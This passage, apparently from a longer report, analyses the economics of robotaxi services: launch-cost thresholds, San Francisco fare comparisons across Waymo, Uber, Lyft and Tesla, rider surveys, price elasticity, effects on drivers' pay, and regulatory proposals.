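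A city needs more people to support a service once launch costs are included. At 11 rides per car, each resident takes nearly three rides a year, and the operator's annual surplus is about $7 per resident. Recovering a $20 million launch cost in five years then takes an urban area of about 550,000 people. The United States has roughly 80 urban areas that large. If a launch cost only $5 million, about 140,000 people would be enough, and a couple of hundred areas would qualify.

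These thresholds depend heavily on the fare. At $12 a ride, a base-case car with 11 rides a day loses about $4 a day, so no number of cars would pay for the launch. A $50,000 car would instead earn a surplus of about $31 a day. At today's costs, services are probably viable only in the busier parts of several dozen large American cities. Cheaper cars and launches could make them viable in most urban areas, but only if operators don't have to pass all the savings on to riders.

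Rural service is much harder, mainly because the launch cost is spread over few rides. In a county of 600 square miles where 12,000 residents each took two rides a year, the nearest of four available cars would be almost eight miles by road from the average rider. A 12-mile trip would therefore take about 20 miles of driving and cost about $24 at the base case's $1.20 per mile driven. A $5 million launch, spread over five years and 24,000 rides a year, would add another $42 to each ride.

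To get that down to $5 a ride, the operator would have to launch in the county for about $600,000. It would need software that can drive on unfamiliar roads with little local testing, and it might rent space at an existing garage instead of building a depot. Remote assistance would also need reliable mobile coverage. Advance booking would let one car chain several trips, and contracts to carry patients or schoolchildren would provide steady demand. Even so, many rural residents couldn't afford a $29 ride, so a regular service would probably need a public subsidy.

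## What will riders pay?

The examples so far have used a flat $15 fare to keep the arithmetic simple. Waymo charges more than that in San Francisco, and usually more than Uber or Lyft would for the same trip. At 19 rides a day, each extra dollar per ride adds about $6,900 a year to a base-case car's revenue, so the economics of the service depend heavily on whether riders keep paying the higher fares.

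### Fares in San Francisco

The best public figures come from Obi (2026), whose app compares ride-hailing prices for the same trip. Obi has published three rounds of San Francisco fares. The first covered nearly 90,000 offers in April 2025, when Waymo cost 31% more than Uber and 41% more than Lyft, according to In Business Magazine's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. The second used 94,348 simulated requests between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026, and Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports the averages.

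The latest round used searches by the app's customers between 1 March and 14 April 2026. Obi (2026) announced the results as percentage changes since December, so the figures in the last column below are estimates made by applying those changes to the winter averages.

| Average offer | April 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | Spring 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | $23.23 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | $18.34 |
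| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | $17.33 |
| Tesla | — | $8.17 | $11.52 |
| Waymo's premium over Uber | 31% | 13% | 27% |
| Waymo's premium over Lyft | 41% | 27% | 34% |

Waymo's premium over Uber fell by $2.63 between April 2025 and the winter. Only 74 cents of that came from Waymo cutting its fares, and the rest came from Uber raising its fares. By spring Waymo had raised its fares faster than Uber or Lyft, and most of the old premium was back.

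A few long or rush-hour trips can pull an average up. The median offers in the winter were lower, at $17.25 for Waymo, $14.94 for Uber and $12.99 for Lyft. Molla reports in *As the race for autonomy heats up* that at peak times in April 2025, Waymo cost about $9.50 more than Uber and $11 more than Lyft, nearly twice the average gap. Waymo can't add cars at rush hour the way Uber adds drivers, so it has to raise the fare or make people wait.

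These are quoted prices, so a $40 Waymo quote counts towards Waymo's average even if the rider takes an Uber instead. The figures also leave out tips, and they cover one rich region where Waymo has more cars than anywhere else. The companies' averages in the spring round may also cover different mixes of trips. Obi notes that Uber's and Lyft's prices per ride rose while their prices per mile fell slightly, because they gave more of the long rides. If so, Waymo's premium on an identical trip was probably larger than the table suggests.

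A busy service doesn't need the premium to cover the cost of a ride. In the base case, a 4.25-mile ride costs $8.66 to provide, so even Lyft's winter fare would leave almost $7. If each car gives only 11 rides a day, the same ride costs about $12.30 and Lyft's fare leaves about $3, so a premium of a few dollars could double the surplus.

### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla's winter fares in San Francisco were less than half of Waymo's, but its cars there had a person at the wheel, so those fares don't indicate the cost of a driverless ride. At the rates used earlier, a 4.25-mile trip in a $50,000 car costs about $6.80 for the car and $7.50 for the driver's time, so Tesla was probably losing money at $8.17 a ride. Axios also thinks Tesla was subsidising fares to win customers. In the winter, its fares did not appear to rise with demand. By spring, the daily average ranged from about $8 to over $14,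 which suggests the introductory pricing was ending.

Tesla's customers also had to wait longer. Tesla had about 156 cars in the area, while Waymo had roughly 1,000. If both fleets had covered the same streets and been equally busy, the nearest Tesla would have been about two and a half times as far away as the nearest Waymo.

The clearest recent price outside San Francisco is Zoox's in Las Vegas. The company planned to start charging there on 10 August 2026, at fares similar to the "comfort" tier on other apps, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026). That tier offers newer, roomier cars for about 20% to 40% more than a standard ride. Zoox bases the fare on the time and distance of the best route, even if the car takes a longer one.

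Comfort rides may be a better comparison for Waymo too. Its Jaguars are luxury cars, and its spring premium over Uber falls within the same 20% to 40% range. About a fifth of Uber's trips are premium rides with a human driver. So some of Waymo's customers may be paying for a nicer car and would pay nearly as much for one with a driver.

### What people say in surveys

In 2025, Obi surveyed more than 500 riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Of those who had used Waymo, 70% preferred it to Uber and Lyft. Among all respondents, 42.7% said they would pay up to $10 more for a robotaxi, according to *In Business Magazine*.

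The 70% comes from people who had already chosen to try a Waymo, so it probably overstates how much everyone else would like one. The 42.7% includes anyone who would pay even a little more, so most respondents apparently wouldn't pay any premium.

Acceptance seems to be growing. According to Obi, 63% of the 2,002 people in a later survey of states with driverless services said they were comfortable with the cars, up from 35% in spring 2025. Nearly half thought driverless cars could become their main ride-hailing option, up from 24%. The surveys covered different places, so part of the change may come from differences in who answered. Women were more cautious than men, with 47% saying they would trust a robotaxi to pick up a child, compared with 57% of men.

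Riders can be comfortable with a robotaxi without being willing to pay more for one. *The Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (2020) analysed a field test in which people rode in an early robotaxi. Their acceptance was closely linked to whether they intended to use the service again (0.79, where 1 would be a perfect link), but only weakly to how much they would pay (0.32). Some were willing to pay extra for new technology, while others thought the fare should be lower because there was no driver.

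### What choice experiments estimate

It costs nothing to tell a survey that you would pay more. A choice experiment makes people weigh the fare against something else. Researchers might offer a $12 ride that arrives in eight minutes and a $15 ride that arrives in three, then ask which one the person would take. After many such choices, they can estimate what each feature is worth:

> dollar value of a feature = effect of the feature on the choice ÷ effect of one dollar of fare

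*A Framework to Integrate Mode Choice in the Design of Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2018) used this method in New York. It estimates that people would pay $25.90 to avoid an hour outside the vehicle, mainly waiting and walking, and $18.60 to avoid an hour inside it. At the outside rate, about 43 cents a minute, Tesla's winter saving of $7.30 compared with Lyft would make up for about 17 extra minutes of waiting.

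Choice experiments on driverless rides have been discouraging for operators. In *Undercutting Transit?*, Kaplan and Helveston (2023) found that people on average would pay a premium for an automated ride only if an attendant was aboard who could help riders. Respondents were least willing to pay for automated rides shared with other passengers, according to George Washington University's *Undercutting Public Transit?* An attendant paid as much as a driver would add about $7.50 to a 4.25-mile ride.

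*Consumer Preferences for Ride Hailing* (2024), a discussion paper from the Saudi research centre KAPSARC, found that people wanted large discounts to ride without a driver, even when the trip took the same time. Safety was a main concern.

These results seem to conflict with Waymo's fares, since thousands of people a day choose a car with no attendant and often pay more for it. This may be because most people in the experiments had probably never ridden in a driverless car. Riders who had used Waymo were 8% to 15% less likely to mention concerns such as safety, hacking or technical failure, though people with fewer concerns may have been the first to try it.

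Another explanation is that the experiments report averages, while a small service needs only the keenest riders. As an invented example, suppose the average person would want a $5 discount to ride without a driver, and that the discounts people want follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $7. About 15% of people would still pay $2.22 extra, which was Waymo's winter premium over Uber. About 24% would ride at equal fares, and half would ride if the robotaxi were $5 cheaper. A premium service could therefore succeed in a market where most people want a discount, and Waymo's current customers may be a poor guide to what the next million will pay.

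### What riders actually do

The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment that charged robotaxi riders different fares, but no operator seems to have published one. For ordinary ride-hailing, the review *Ride hailing and urban transportation* cites a 2016 study by Cohen and colleagues that used Uber's surge prices to measure how many people accept a ride as the fare rises. They estimated that for every dollar riders spent on UberX, riders got $1.60 of value beyond the fare. Many riders would therefore pay far more than they do if they had no alternative, but a robotaxi operator can't collect much of this extra value while Uber offers a similar ride for less.

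The closest thing to an experiment on robotaxis comes from China. In May 2022, a large ride-hailing platform added robotaxis in one district of a major city, at about the same fare as an ordinary car. Riders could request a robotaxi, a human driver, or both. If they chose both, the platform assigned a car based on its dispatching needs, without considering who the rider was.

*Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,813 people who got at least one robotaxi with 9,407 who requested both a robotaxi and a human-driven car but never got a robotaxi. It measured how each group's weekly rides changed from the four months before the launch to the four months after. Robotaxi riders took 0.175 more rides a week, or about nine more a year, than the other group's change would predict. This was an increase of 23.2%. Their rides from requests that didn't include a robotaxi also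 rose, by 10.2%.

The true effect may be smaller. Someone who requests ten rides has more chances to get a robotaxi than someone who requests two, so the robotaxi riders probably included more people whose travel was increasing anyway. Shen and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching each robotaxi rider with a similar person who had requested a robotaxi in the same week but got a human driver, and they still found an increase. The rise in ordinary rides is less certain, because it almost disappeared when they compared robotaxi riders with people who had never requested one.

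The study shows that people ride more after trying a robotaxi at the normal price. Riders weren't asked to pay extra, so the study can't show whether they would.

American data cover Waymo, which usually charges extra, but riders were not randomly assigned to use it. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to follow 268 Uber customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area who first used Waymo's app in the second half of 2025.

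| Rides per person, January–June | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo adopters | 22.8 | 25.3 | +11.0% |
| Uber riders who never used Waymo | 12.9 | 11.4 | −11.6% |

Uber trips fell by almost the same proportion in both groups, 13.8% for the Waymo adopters and 13.2% for the others. The adopters' Waymo rides therefore seem to have been additional trips, or to have replaced something other than Uber. But the adopters were already unusually heavy users, and they may have tried Waymo because they were about to travel more.

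Riders may also pay a premium without noticing it. *NBER's Do Rideshare Users Comparison Shop? (2026)* summarizes a study of Uber and Lyft in New York by Fossett, Luca and Xu. They compared the companies' prices for 2,238 identical trips and found an average difference of $3.50, or about 14% of the fare, with neither company consistently cheaper. Yet only 16% of people who opened one app on a given day also opened the other. Not checking the other app would make sense only if a rider valued their time at $209 an hour or took more than seven minutes to check a price.

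Waymo's winter premium over Uber was smaller than this $3.50, so some of Waymo's customers may simply have opened its app first. This gives Waymo another reason to want riders on its own app, where they don't see an Uber driver's price next to Waymo's. It also means a cheaper newcomer could take a long time to win riders who never look at the newcomer's fares.

### What a higher fare buys

The most obvious saving for Waymo riders is the tip. Someone who tips an Uber driver 15% pays $20.09 for the average winter ride, slightly more than Waymo's $19.69. Waymo is still more expensive for riders who don't tip.

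Riders may pay more for privacy. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) interviewed 18 people in China who had recently used a robotaxi. They described the car as a semi-private space where they felt freer to do their own thing, although they knew they were on camera. They also liked the predictable driving and the clear routes and prices. Some thought a cautious car that obeys the law was safer than a human driver and removed the risk of an argument with one, while others were anxious about having less control.

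Taxi passengers normally make requests by talking to the driver. In *Willingness to pay for automated taxis*, Yin and Cherchi (2022) tested two replacements for this, a way to change the destination during the trip and a chat with a remote operator.

Waiting and walking count against robotaxis. Waymo had the longest waits of the three services in Obi's 2025 study. Deng and He's interviewees disliked fixed pickup and drop-off points, overcautious driving and sometimes dirty cars. MediaPost's *Never Mind Peace, Give Waymo A Chance* (2026) describes a group who couldn't find their Waymo, which drove away before they realised it was inside a car park.

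The table adds these up using the New York estimate of 43 cents a minute. It assumes that a Waymo takes four minutes longer to arrive than an Uber and stops a two-minute walk away.

| Extra cost of choosing Waymo over Uber | Winter 2025–26 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fare | $2.22 | $4.89 |
| Four minutes of waiting | $1.73 | $1.73 |
| Two minutes of walking | $0.86 | $0.86 |
| Total for a rider who never tips | $4.81 | $7.48 |
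| Total for a rider who would tip 15% | $2.19 | $4.73 |

A rider who compares both apps and still picks Waymo must value its nicer car, privacy and other advantages at more than these totals. Shorter waits and better pickup points would be worth up to $2.59 a ride to that rider, more than Waymo's winter premium over Uber. An operator that made these improvements could raise fares by part of that amount, or keep fares the same and attract more riders.

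### Is the premium just novelty?

Molla attributes Waymo's higher fares to novelty, and in January 2026 Obi's chief executive, Ashwini Anburajan, suggested that the novelty was wearing off in the Bay Area. The argument is plausible, because people will pay extra once to try a driverless car. If novelty were the main reason for the premium, the premium should shrink as people get used to the cars, and many should go back to Uber.

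The premium did shrink during 2025, but then most of it came back. This happened in the city where residents have had the longest time to get used to paying for driverless rides, apart from Phoenix. Waymo's share of spending has also held up. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, reports YipitData estimates that robotaxis had reached 15% of the value of bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix by August 2026, and that Waymo's share was still growing. (Since its fares are higher, its share of rides would be lower. At a 27% premium, 15% of spending is about 12% of rides.)

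A growing share could still reflect novelty, because new customers can replace those who get bored, so it is more useful to follow the same people. The 268 adopters in YipitData's panel had all taken their first Waymo ride between several weeks and a year before the first half of 2026. In those six months, they averaged about 16 trips on Uber and about nine on Lyft and Waymo combined. If they used Lyft as much as before, about five of the nine were on Waymo. That is more than someone would take just out of curiosity, but less than one a month.

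In China, the increase in rides lasted through the four months that Shen and colleagues studied, and they consider novelty an unlikely explanation. But four months is a short time to judge whether riders have formed a habit, and the fares were ordinary.

Novelty probably explains many first rides but not much of the current premium. A shortage of cars at busy times better explains part of it. In April 2025, Waymo's premium nearly doubled at 6 p.m., and riders' enjoyment of a driverless car shouldn't change that much with the time of day. The part of the premium due to scarcity could disappear as Waymo adds thousands of cars, even if riders like the service as much as ever.

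### Waymo's subscription

In June 2026 Waymo began inviting its most frequent riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to join Waymo Premier, which costs $29.99 a month. Members get priority when the app assigns cars, up to five free cancellations a month and 10% of each fare back as credit (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*).

*Waymo's monthly membership seems like a bad deal* (Miller, 2026) argues that members get little for their money, which is true for most riders. The credit covers the membership fee only after a member spends about $300 on fares in a month, or 13 rides at the estimated average spring fare. Even the adopters in YipitData's panel, who were heavy users, took only about four rides a month across all apps.

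| Waymo rides a month | Fares | Credit | Gain or loss after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $93 | $9 | −$21 |
| 13 | $302 | $30 | About zero |
| 40 | $929 | $93 | +$63 |

Priority could be worth more than the credit. If it saves five minutes of waiting on each ride, a member who values waiting time at 43 cents a minute gains $2.16 a ride and recovers the fee after 14 rides, even without the credit. But when every car is busy at 6 p.m., giving a member a shorter wait makes somebody else wait longer.

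The main benefit to Waymo is probably loyalty. Someone who has paid $30 and has credit to spend will open Waymo's app first, and the New York study suggests that most people won't then check Uber's price. But a flat 10% credit is as generous at rush hour as at quiet times. In the imaginary town, the last few rush-hour rides cost $27.58 each to provide, while an extra ride at 2 p.m. cost $3.61. A larger credit outside busy hours would fill more idle cars for the same money.

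### Chinese fares

Many of Deng and He's interviewees first tried a robotaxi because it was cheap or they were curious. Fares were as low as 7 or 8 yuan, about $1, compared with about 30 yuan for an ordinary ride. Deng and He recruited the interviewees through social media, and all were between 19 and 29, so older or richer riders may care less about the price.

A $1 fare can't support a business. In the earlier example of a $28,000 Chinese car, a 4.25-mile ride costs $3.39, including $1.80 in running costs, so an operator charging $1 would lose less money by leaving the car parked. Pony.ai could hardly have reached positive unit economics in Guangzhou at such prices, so its riders there must usually pay much more.

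Ordinary Chinese fares look sustainable. A 30-yuan fare (a little over $4) covers the example car's costs with about 80 cents to spare, and the riders Shen and colleagues studied showed no sign of losing interest in robotaxis at normal prices. There is much less evidence that Chinese riders would pay a premium like Waymo's. In *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2025) surveyed travellers in Wuhan, where Baidu runs a large service, but measured demand by how often people said they would choose a robotaxi in ten scenarios. Raising fares for real passengers a few yuan at a time would be a better test.

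## How will fares change as fleets grow?

Waymo can charge more than Uber partly because it runs short of cars at busy times. It will need about five times today's rides to fill the 20,000 cars it reportedly plans to have by the end of 2027, and some of the new riders will come only if fares fall.

### Pricing a scarce fleet

In the imaginary town used earlier, 200 people an hour want a ride between 5 and 7 p.m. at a fare of $15, but an operator with 75 cars can carry only 150 of them. It can turn away 50 people an hour or raise the fare until only 150 still want a ride. The higher fare brings in more money for the same driving, and the rides go to the people willing to pay the most for them.

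How far the fare has to rise depends on price elasticity, the percentage change in rides demanded when the fare changes by one percent. At an elasticity of −0.8, a 1% increase loses 0.8% of rides. If the elasticity is the same at every fare, then:

> rides wanted per hour = 200 × (fare ÷ $15)^elasticity

| Cars | Rides the fleet can give per hour | Fare that just fills the cars at −0.8 | Fare that just fills the cars at −2 |
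|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 150 | $21.49 | $17.32 |
| 100 | 200 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 125 | 250 | $11.35 | $13.42 |

The operator with 125 cars could keep the fare at $15 and leave 25 of them parked, but each parked car would still cost $96 a day.

### When does a fare cut pay?

Suppose the operator with 100 cars cuts its fare by 20%, from $15 to $12, all day. If we estimate the change in rides by multiplying the percentage change in fare by the elasticity, rides rise by 16% at an elasticity of −0.8 and by 40% at −2. In the table, contribution is the daily revenue left after the cars' own costs.

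| Per day | $15 fare | $12 fare, elasticity −0.8 | $12 fare, elasticity −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides | 1,900 | 2,204 | 2,660 |
| Revenue | $28,500 | $26,448 | $31,920 |
| Contribution, same 100 cars | $12,050 | $8,900 | $12,730 |
| Contribution, if extra rides need extra cars | $12,050 | $7,370 | $8,890 |

If the price elasticity of demand is −2, the fare cut raises revenue by 12%, but contribution rises by less than 6% because each extra ride costs $3.61 to run. If the operator has to buy 40 more cars to carry the new riders, contribution falls by about a quarter.

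A 20% fare cut needs 36% more rides to pay for itself when the cars have idle hours, and 90% more when they don't. Fare cuts therefore make much more sense at 2 p.m., when cars are often idle, than at 6 p.m., when most are busy. They also make sense for an operator that has already bought too many cars.

### How sensitive are riders?

The best-known estimates of the price elasticity of demand for rides come from Uber's surge pricing, which multiplies the normal fare when drivers are scarce. Uber's software calculated a precise multiplier and then rounded it, so two riders in nearly identical conditions could see different fares. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) compared how often such riders booked, using almost 50 million records from 2015. Its elasticity estimates mostly lie between −0.4 and −0.6.

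A tax increase in Chicago gives a rough check on how strongly riders respond to price. In January 2020 the city raised its tax on a solo weekday ride to or from downtown from 72 cents to $3. Downtown pickups and drop-offs fell by 10.6%, according to *The Short-term Impact of Congestion Taxes on Ridesourcing Demand and Traffic Congestion* (2022). If the average ride cost about $15 before the change, the price rose by 15% and the elasticity was about −0.7. The 10.6% includes shared rides, which became more popular because their tax rose less, so solo riders probably reacted more strongly.

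At these elasticities, an operator that cuts its fares loses money. But both figures measure quick reactions, and people take time to change their habits. *Iterative Network Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (2023) gives the example of a trip whose fare drops from $20 to $10. Demand may rise modestly at first and then keep growing for weeks, as commuters decide not to renew their monthly parking passes.

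A small company also has more to gain from a fare cut than Uber did in 2015. Robotaxis provide about 12% of rides in San Francisco. If a lower fare drew 5% of human-driven rides to robotaxis, robotaxi rides would rise by 37%. If robotaxis already had half the market, drawing the same share of human-driven rides would add only 5%. An operator's incentive to cut fares therefore weakens as it grows.

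### Filling 20,000 cars

Some of the added cars will go to new cities. MBI Deep Dives quotes an estimate that the metropolitan areas Waymo serves have about 27% of American ride-hailing demand, and that those it has announced or signalled have another 43%. If Waymo did equally well in all of them, it would provide 2.6 times as many rides as it does now at today's fares.

Reaching five times would still require rides to nearly double. If lower fares alone had to produce that increase, a $15 fare would have to fall to $10.80 at an elasticity of −2, or to $6.60 at −0.8. The base-case ride costs $8.66, so a $6.60 fare would lose money on every trip.

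A bigger fleet attracts riders even without a fare cut. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) studied a change at Lyft that increased drivers' activity. Riders opened the app more often and completed more of the rides they requested, although the effect was concentrated in a few very busy areas.

Larger fleets will likely shorten waits, which benefits riders even if fares stay the same. Goldszmidt, Muir and colleagues estimated from field experiments at Lyft that riders value their time at about $19 an hour. If quadrupling a fleet cuts the wait from six minutes to three, riders benefit about as much as they would from a 95-cent fare cut.

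Most of the new rides will have to come from new customers. Even the heavy users in YipitData's panel, whose total rides rose by 11%, seem to have taken only about ten Waymo rides a year each. At that rate, filling 20,000 cars would take about 13 million customers.

Robotaxi services have room to grow among people who already pay for rides. In a 2026 survey by the University of Southern California's Schaeffer research centre, 5% of Los Angeles County residents had used a driverless service in the past year, while 28% had used one with a driver. Wider coverage and shorter waits could win many of those riders, so over the next two years Waymo's fares seem more likely to settle near Uber's and Lyft's than to collapse.

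### Cheaper than what?

Robotaxis can reach much larger markets if they get cheap enough to replace private cars, buses and trains. The table compares the $8.66 base-case cost of a 4.25-mile robotaxi trip with the price of the alternatives.

| Alternative | Price of the trip | Price per mile | Base-case cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven ride in San Francisco | $16.95 | $3.99 | 0.5 |
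| New car, all costs of owning it | $3.64 | $0.86 | 2.4 |
| New York subway | $3.00 | $0.71 | 2.9 |
| Car already owned, fuel and upkeep only | $1.23 | $0.29 | 7.0 |

The ride-hailing price is the median in Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, and the table assumes that the median ride is also 4.25 miles. The car figures come from the American Automobile Association (AAA), as reported in *What Is the Total Cost of Owning a Car?* by Bradley and Myhre-Nunes. A new car driven 15,000 miles a year costs $12,863 annually, including 29 cents a mile for fuel and upkeep. The per-mile figure is up from 24 cents in AAA's *Your Driving Costs* (2025), mostly because of fuel.

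Even with a free car and free insurance, the base-case robotaxi would only just match the full cost of owning a car, because its running costs alone are 85 cents per paid mile. The $28,000 Chinese car described earlier would do slightly better, at 80 cents per paid mile.

Without shared rides, robotaxi fares probably can't match the 29 cents a mile it costs to drive a car someone already owns, because electricity, tyres and repairs alone cost the base-case operator 31 cents per paid mile.

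Robotaxis could much more easily replace cars that people rarely drive. About $8,500 of the yearly cost of a new car depends little on mileage, so the owner saves that much by giving it up. At a fare of $15 for 4.25 miles, a household would save money by replacing any new car that it drives less than about 2,600 miles a year with robotaxis. If fares fell to the base-case cost of $2.04 a mile, the threshold would rise to about 4,900 miles.

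These figures overstate the case for robotaxis, because cars driven less lose value more slowly and many second cars are old. If an old car costs $3,500 a year to keep, the threshold at today's $15 fare is only about 1,100 miles. *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the Southern California Law Review, also notes that buying and driving an older used car may remain cheaper for some time.

A household that keeps its car will compare each robotaxi fare with the 29 cents a mile it costs to drive. Modest fare cuts may therefore win few trips from car owners at first. Once a household sells a car, though, it may start taking several robotaxi rides a week.

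Robotaxis can compete with public transport before they match its fares, because they often save time. A rider who values their time at $19 an hour would pay $8.66 for a robotaxi instead of $3 for the subway if it saved about 18 minutes. At $12 an hour, it would have to save about 28 minutes. Three friends splitting the $8.66 fare would pay less than three subway fares, so they wouldn't need to save any time.

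### Who keeps the savings?

A company can keep much of a cost saving if its riders have nowhere else to go. With a constant elasticity, its most profitable fare is:

> fare = cost of an extra ride ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ size of the elasticity)

At a cost of $8.66, the fare is $14.43 if the company faces an elasticity of −2.5 and $10.83 if it faces one of −5. The elasticity here is for that company's own rides when its rivals' fares stay the same. Each additional rival makes it easier for riders to leave, which pushes the fare closer to cost. (The formula has no answer for elasticities weaker than −1. A company in that position would gain by raising its fare until riders became more sensitive.)

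Cheaper driverless cars don't always lead to cheaper rides, according to Lian and van Ryzin's *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (2025), which models a fixed driverless fleet alongside a flexible pool of human drivers. In their model, if one company owns all the driverless cars and runs them on a separate app, fares end up higher than in a market with only human drivers. Splitting riders between two apps makes both less efficient, since the nearest free car may be on the other app. Fares end up lower if several driverless suppliers compete on an app that also has human drivers.

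San Francisco is closer to the case where fares are high, because Waymo operates most of the driverless cars there and has its own app, although Tesla and Zoox are growing.

Rivals also have little effect on fares if riders don't compare prices, and only 16.1% of people who open Uber or Lyft also open the other. Fossett, Luca and Xu (2025) estimate in *Leaving Money on the Dashboard* that this lack of comparison adds more than $300 million a year to the two companies' bookings in New York City. A service that showed all the fares together would help, but Uber's terms restrict price-comparison services that use its data.

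The same habit of not comparing prices would make a robotaxi operator's fare cut less effective. Suppose robotaxis have 12% of rides, and a 20% fare cut would persuade a third of other riders to switch if they saw it. If everyone compared prices, robotaxi rides would more than triple. If only 16.1% did, rides would rise by 39%, just above the 36% needed for the cut to pay for itself when otherwise idle cars serve the extra rides. The operator might reasonably decide to keep its fares unchanged and spend the money on advertising.

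### What has happened to drivers' pay?

Uber and Lyft can respond to robotaxis by lowering fares, taking a smaller fee or paying drivers differently. In San Francisco they have mostly taken a smaller fee. According to Gridwise, the median fee per trip fell from $3.10 in the second quarter of 2024 to $1.64 in the second quarter of 2026, while the median price stayed at $16.95. Drivers earned 16% more per quarter.

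Riders saved a little after inflation, but drivers received most of the benefit. The platforms don't have much more to give up. Cutting the $16.95 price by 20% would take $3.39 off each trip. Giving up their whole fee would cover $1.64 of that, and most of the remaining $1.75 would have to come out of drivers' pay.

Los Angeles drivers' trips per hour fell by nearly 10% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with 5.3% across five cities with robotaxis and 2.6% nationwide, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that drivers there have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. Platforms reduced their share of the fare by only 3.3% in Los Angeles, compared with 46.3% in San Francisco.

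Robotaxis alone can't explain that contrast, because their share of spending is about 15% in both cities. Gridwise also cautions that its comparison can't separate their effect from other changes in each market. The conclusion about San Francisco drivers also depends on timing, and it would have been the opposite in July 2025. Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* reports that pay per trip in the city fell by 3.1% between July 2024 and July 2025, while it rose by 3.4% nationwide.

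A drivers' union in Atlanta says its members have had fewer fares, lower pay and longer gaps between rides since Waymo launched there in June 2025 (Axios, *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*, 2026). The union is campaigning for limits on robotaxis, but its account of longer gaps is consistent with the fall in trips per hour.

Hourly pay can understate how much a fare cut hurts drivers. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) found that when Uber raised fares, drivers earned more per hour at first. They then worked longer hours and spent less of that time with a passenger, which pulled hourly earnings back down. A fare cut should work in reverse, with some drivers leaving and the rest getting busier. Hourly pay could then recover even with far fewer drivers working.

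### Could robotaxis make waits longer?

Robotaxis could lower fares but leave riders waiting longer, according to a model from the University of Maryland. In *Evolution of Ride Services*, Noh, Tunca and Xu compare a platform such as Uber with a company that owns its driverless cars, assuming that riders care about both the fare and the wait. The platform can attract drivers by offering them a larger share of the fare, while the robotaxi company has to buy its cars in advance.

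Maryland Smith's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) explains that when a robotaxi company enters with low fares, the ride-hailing platform matches them, and the cheap rides attract people who would otherwise have travelled another way. More riders then compete for each car. The total number of cars can even fall, presumably because some drivers stop working when fares drop.

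An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A town has 100 drivers, 80 busy and 20 free. Ten robotaxis arrive and fares fall by 20%. At an elasticity of −0.8, riders then keep about 93 cars busy. If eight drivers stop driving, 102 cars remain and only nine are free. By the pickup rule used earlier, the nearest free car is almost 50% farther away than before.

Noh and colleagues find that in larger markets the platform often attracts more riders and earns higher profits than the robotaxi company, even if the platform's costs are higher. When riders are impatient and the robotaxi company's costs are high, its arrival can leave society worse off overall.

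But longer waits don't necessarily make riders worse off. If the wait in the example grew from four minutes to six, each rider would lose about 63 cents' worth of time by Lyft's estimate, while the fare fell by $3. The companies and drivers would bear most of the loss. "Congestion" in the model also seems to mean too many riders for the available cars, rather than traffic jams.

So far the price war hasn't happened. Waymo entered San Francisco with higher fares than Uber, and fares for human-driven rides there stayed flat. The model may describe a later stage, when operators have thousands of cars to fill.

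Owning the cars could also make a robotaxi company harder to beat than the model implies. Once it has bought them, it loses less by running them than by parking them as long as fares stay above $3.61 a ride. Drivers, who have to pay for petrol and give up free time, will stop well before fares fall that low. The company might lose a lot of money, but its cars would stay on the road and keep waits short. The platform could also lose its advantage if robotaxis became much cheaper to run.

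### Regulating fares and traffic

*Regulating Robotaxis* argues that the market is likely to end up with very few companies, because large fleets are cheaper to run and give better service. Uber and Lyft can't raise fares too far today, since riders can drive or take a bus instead. If cheap robotaxis led people to sell their cars and cities to cut bus routes, a dominant company could raise its fares.

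The article's first remedy is competition. It proposes letting any qualified company enter, banning contracts that lock people into one network, and giving riders access to competing networks in one place. Showing every fare on one screen would address the habit that Fossett and colleagues measured, because a cheaper newcomer wouldn't have to persuade people to open another app. Waymo would probably object for the same reason it is leaving Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta.

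If one company dominates anyway, the article proposes that fares be transparent and the same for every rider. An operator could still charge more at 6 p.m., but it couldn't charge a particular person more because their phone data suggested they would pay. The drawback is that it also couldn't offer a personal discount to someone who would otherwise stay at home. The article proposes helping people on low incomes through subsidies.

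It also calls for operators, individually or together, to eventually have enough cars for an emergency. A spare base-case car costs $35,000 a year even if it never moves, so 1,000 spare cars would cost $35 million a year.

Reducing traffic requires different rules. The article considers a tax on miles driven and congestion pricing, a charge for using busy roads at busy times. A tax of 10 cents on every mile, including those without passengers, would add 72 cents to a 4.25-mile base-case ride, or 82 cents at Waymo's third-quarter share of empty miles. This would give operators a reason to drive fewer empty miles, which a flat tax on each ride would not.

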